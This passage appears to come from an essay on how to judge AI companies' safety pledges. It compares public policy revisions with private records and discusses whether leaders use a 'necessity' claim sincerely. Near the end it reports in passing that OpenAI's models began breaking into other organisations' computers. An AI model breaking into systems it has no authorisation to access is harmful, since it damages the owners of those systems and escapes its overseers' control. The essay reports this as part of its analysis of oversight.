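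By that standard the record is mixed. Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Altman did postpone OpenAI's until the company could "make confident safety decisions", but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Anthropic gave up something by waiting 14 days and admitting outside evaluators, though not much for the company that was then leading. The text of the February revision does not show why managers made it. They may have concluded that a lone pause would make the world less safe, or they may have wanted to remove an obstacle and found a respectable reason.

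Public documents are much better evidence of what companies have promised. A reader can compare versions of a policy, find the conditions that would require a company to stop, and check later whether it did. Readers can also find contradictions, such as Johnson's two positions on halting. But public documents can't show how close a rival is, because each company can only guess at the others' unreleased models.

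Private records reveal more about motives. Historians learned from letters between General Motors engineers that the company knew of alternatives to lead, but the public read those letters decades too late to help anyone. With AI, some of this evidence is coming out sooner. Basu notes that on the day of the White House accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety concerns raised by people inside the company, some months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. If outside evaluators with employee-like access can publish what they find, they may reveal whether managers use the necessity claim the same way in private meetings as in public, and whether anyone in those meetings checks it.
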